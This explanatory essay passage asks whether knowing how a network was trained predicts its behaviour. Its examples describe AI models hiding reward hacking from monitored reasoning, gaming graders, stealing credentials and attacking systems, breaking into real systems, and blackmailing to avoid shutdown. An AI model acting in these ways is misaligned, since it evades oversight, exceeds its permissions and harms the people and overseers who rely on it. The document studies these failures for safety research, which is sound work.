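How well an audit works depends heavily on whether the model conceals its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and cleared two harmless ones.

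### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training. Planting a behaviour usually takes a short burst of extra training, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that this changes the weights mainly in a few directions. A behaviour that emerged over the whole of training may be spread much more widely. Results also depend on how the behaviour was planted. Across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and nobody knows which type is more like a future model with a real hidden objective. On the other hand, some planted behaviours have also been through training designed to hide them, which could make them harder to find than most behaviours learned in ordinary training.

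In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An automated system searched for odd model behaviours, such as a particular coding mistake, and edited the prompt to see what made them stop. An AI agent then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could only read the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools helped, although all three had done so in earlier games with planted behaviours. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

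This is good reason for caution about causal claims, but it doesn't settle how useful the tools are in general, because most of the behaviours were simple and the conversation often already contained the relevant clues. The tools may be more useful for detecting what a model represents, for example that it is being tested, than for predicting what it will do after an edit.

How much a result tells us about a method depends on how the planted case differs from a real one. The artificial features that most autoencoders missed were sparse, straight directions, which is the structure autoencoders assume, so that failure is strong evidence against them. Failing to find a behaviour that a model was trained to conceal is weaker evidence against a method. Success on a compiled network or an easy auditing target shows that a method can work, but not that it will work on a mechanism nobody designed.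 Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims about such mechanisms, when based on a tool's output, as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the network's activity and seen the predicted effect.

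## Does knowing how a network was trained tell us how it will behave?

Interpretability methods are still unreliable for studying mechanisms that researchers did not deliberately put in a network, so researchers may learn more from how a network was trained than from its internals. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this approach for brains as well as artificial networks, and want neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

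### The training-recipe view

Blake Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, gave the fullest statement of the view in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). The people who build a network choose its objective, its learning rule and its architecture, which determines how signals can flow between units. Training then determines what each unit responds to. Richards and colleagues propose organising research on the brain around the same three components. Hasson and colleagues cite both papers when they describe FaceNet's performance as a joint product of these components and the training set, and the view underlies their description of networks as glass boxes.

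Lillicrap and Kording's argument is partly practical. Someone given a trained image recogniser, with no account of how it learned, could sort pictures with it but would have little idea how to change it, whereas someone with the training recipe could build variants for other tasks. They also point out that the human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, while a brain has more than 100 trillion connections. That is at best one bit for every 16,000 or so connections, so the genome cannot specify them individually and must instead encode something far more compact than the finished brain.

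Saying that a recipe provides understanding could mean that knowing it lets someone build the system, explain its behaviour afterwards, or predict its behaviour in advance. Nobody disputes that recipes let people build networks. But building requires little insight. Dog breeders, for example, produced hundreds of breeds without knowing about genes. Lillicrap and Kording make the stronger claim that recipes support "useful and interesting interventions and predictions".

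The training data complicate this claim. Lillicrap and Kording prefer recipes because they are short, whereas a trained network may have no short description. But they admit that the data are not short either. Someone could be shown every picture and label in ImageNet and still not grasp the whole. The readable part of a recipe therefore leaves out the data, which Lillicrap and Kording themselves say supply most of what the network learns.

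### Forecasting the loss

Developers can forecast a language model's loss before they train the model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became.

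Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about as much computing to train, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried. Other researchers later refitted the formula and got different constants, but its general form held up. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, shortly after GPT-4's training began, it had forecast the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

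We can predict a model's loss from its training recipe, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text and does not show what the model will be able or inclined to do. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

### A misplaced penalty

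Researchers can explain a network's behaviour more easily when they can compare networks that differ in only one aspect of their training. For example, when Tian and colleagues retrained a face recogniser with more Asian faces, its advantage on white faces reversed. They could attribute the reversal to the change in training data without examining the network's internals.

Google described a more troubling case in October 2026. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not writing about its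 shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

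In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. That comparison makes the explanation convincing, although it involves only two runs. The direction of the change was also predictable, because in 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

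But the prediction would have required knowing the recipe that Google actually ran, which differed from the one it intended. Developers do not always know what they have put into a network, even if it is a glass box in principle. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them, and found faults in more than 10 per cent of those in use, including broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking.

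### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports the best-known failure to predict a model's behaviour from its training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they briefly trained the finished model further on a small data set. The data paired 6,000 requests for computer code with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code. It also produced answers recommending expired medicines to a bored user, praising Hitler and declaring that AI should enslave humans, though the data covered none of these subjects.

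Before publishing, the researchers asked other people to predict the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the experts they surveyed found it highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that he knew of no earlier theory that implied it.

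The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions selected by Betley and colleagues. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objects to this selection and finds the results for another model, Qwen-2.5, unremarkable on the cleanest test. Later experiments address much of that objection. Turner and colleagues used other narrow data sets and got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from models with only 14 billion parameters, and 99 per cent of the answers were coherent.

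Betley and colleagues also varied the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on insecure code mostly did not when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. The flaws alone were evidently not enough, and it also mattered that the assistant was deceiving the user. Evans suggests that the model learns to imitate a character who would write such answers. Its original training text contains many people who are malicious in general, but hardly anyone who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else, so the general character is easier to learn. He adds that nobody has a full explanation.

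In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to avoid the general solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. Misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the advice fell, and no schedule that taught the advice equally well left the model much better behaved elsewhere. This fits Evans's suggestion, but also any other account in which the general solution is easier to reach.

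### Similar training, different results

A good explanation of emergent misalignment should also help us predict how far bad behaviour will spread in new cases. Several teams have since trained models to misbehave on narrow tasks, many of them with reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored instead of the model being given examples to imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment after rewarding bad advice, but not after a model had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did find it after reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew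 allowed cheating.

| Experiment | What the model learned to do | How far the misbehaviour spread |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Write insecure code | To unrelated conversations |
| Wang and colleagues | Cheat on real programming tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cheat on Anthropic's programming tasks, after reading documents written for the experiment | To sabotage and cooperation with malicious people |
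| Qi and colleagues | Cheat in 80 training environments | To cyberattacks in simulations and other harmful acts, but only where there was a grader to satisfy or a reward to gain |

The model that Qi and colleagues trained stole credentials and attacked outside systems in simulated tests to obtain an answer key. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, whereas training on insecure code had affected models' behaviour generally. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tentatively explains this difference by suggesting that the model may treat cheating as part of passing its training, much as insecure code is excusable when someone requests it for a class. This is plausible, but one could have explained the opposite results just as plausibly. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had also learned to cheat during training, but its misbehaviour spread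 widely.

Even the company that trained a model may struggle to explain its behaviour afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic had access to every detail of the training and still "could not identify a single root cause". It hypothesises that newer training environments led to a later improvement.

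Anthropic has changed its explanation of why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests that threatened it with shutdown. It first suspected the later stages of training. According to Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?*, it now attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Both explanations concern how the model was trained, but knowing how it was trained did not by itself show which was right.

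### One recipe, many networks

A training recipe usually leaves some things to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and these can affect how the network behaves. After training from starting weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the toy unit introduced earlier output 2.05 for the inputs 2 and 1. Had it started from weights of zero, it would have fitted the training example just as well but output 1.6 for those inputs.

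Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen measured the same effect in a real network in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on one data set for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

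The training data evidently contained too few such pairs to determine how a copy would treat them. Knowing the recipe therefore made it possible to predict performance on familiar cases to within about a percentage point, but was almost no help in predicting performance on these pairs. Evans reports similar variation in emergent misalignment, where models with the same starting point and data end up misaligned to different degrees.

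Two networks can also learn different things from the same data set. In an experiment on what Evans calls subliminal learning, researchers made a model favour owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that might be associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then favoured owls about 60 per cent of the time. This worked when both models derived from the same original model, but not when, for example, one came from OpenAI and the other from Meta. A person who read all the training data would have found nothing about owls. The effect presumably depends on details of the weights that the two models share.

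### The grid-cell dispute

Neuroscientists also use training recipes to explain why the brain has the cells it has. A grid cell, found in the entorhinal cortex, is active whenever an animal passes through any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Around 2018, several groups trained networks to track position from speed and direction of movement, and found units with grid-like patterns of activity. This suggested that brains have grid cells because they, too, have to track position this way.

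Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested the suggestion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training thousands of such networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended heavily on the output they were trained to produce. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids. Grids appeared when the network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location, and the experimenters had given those cells' responses a suitable width and a particular profile, with a peak surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these choices, which were made to produce grids, explained the grids better than the task did.

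Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had produced some of the earlier networks, replied that their published theory already specified which profiles would lead to grids, and that the new results agreed with it. If they are right, the theory successfully predicted what the networks would do from how they were trained. But the explanation of grid cells changes, because tracking one's position is not enough to produce them. The explanation now needs evidence that the brain trains itself on signals with the right profile, which the networks cannot provide because their designers chose the profile.

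Inferring how a system learned from its resemblance to a trained network is no safer than predicting a network's behaviour from its training. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several models matched the scans about as well as the best one did. The leading models included one trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. A researcher using these scores to infer the brain's objective could have chosen any of them. A stricter test, based on how each region relates to all the others, separated the models, but even the top-ranked ones often failed it.

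### Tracking mechanisms as they form

Some researchers combine the two approaches by changing how a network is trained and examining what happens inside it. Nanda and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tracked a network's modular addition procedure through grokking. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic did it for language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

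An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. It normally needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each word with the word before it. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a brief period early in training, when models also suddenly become better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed no such change. The researchers then used their understanding of the mechanism to alter the architecture so that a single head could combine each word with the one before it. With this change, one-layer models improved in the same way, and larger models improved earlier than they had before. In large models, however, the only evidence that induction heads cause most of the improvement was that the two appeared at the same time.

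Wang and colleagues applied the idea to emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Their search had several steps:

1. They put 44 test questions to both versions and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activity and kept the ten features that most reliably made it misbehave.
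3. They subtracted the same directions from the fine-tuned models, which reduced the misbehaviour.
4. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten.

The most powerful feature responded mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the original model had learned many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one because this makes bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The character's other habits are strengthened with it. This supports Evans's suggestion with evidence from inside the model, and it connects the training objective to a particular change in the model's internal activity.

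Next they varied the share of bad answers in the training data, keeping each data set at 6,000 examples. Models trained on health advice began to misbehave in tests when 25 per cent of the examples were bad, and models trained on computer code did so at 75 per cent. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent, when the misbehaviour score was still zero. Someone who knew only how the models were trained and how they scored in the tests would have missed this change.

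The meaning of this change is less clear. Evans says that diluting bad data with good data can confine misbehaviour to situations that resemble the bad examples, so the models trained on 5 per cent bad data may have been misaligned in ways that the 44 questions did not cover. Alternatively, the feature may have become more active without affecting the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, because the behaviour was known and obvious and they had only a brief period of fine-tuning to examine.

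A model's internal activity before fine-tuning also gives some information about how it will behave afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded this activity as models processed test questions, and used it to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning on bad data. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. But the researchers had to fit them to scores from models that had already been fine-tuned in this way, so this is still far from a forecast made without any examples.

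### What each approach supplies

Knowing how a network was trained is more useful than inspecting its internals for working out where a behaviour came from and how to change it. An active toxic persona feature is a sign that something has gone wrong, but the cause is in the training data, and the most practical remedy is to train on different data. After training on insecure code had misaligned a model, Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Similarly, Google's engineers would have been very unlikely to find a misplaced penalty by reading weights.

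Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which of the possible solutions a particular run has reached. The 100 copies of BERT shared a training procedure, so knowing the procedure could not help anyone distinguish the copy that always failed on swapped sentences from the one that got two thirds of them right. A behavioural test could distinguish them, but only once someone had thought of it. Evans describes a model trained on cookery recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When users asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelance work, but when they asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Testers would have judged the model safe if they had never mentioned the sea.

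Reliable methods for inspecting a network's internals would be most valuable in cases like this, but Evans thinks current ones do not work well without evidence from behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested one version of the problem by repeating the first step of their search with only the fine-tuning data and none of the test questions. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features that had risen most, but someone would have had to read through those 100 and recognise which one mattered.
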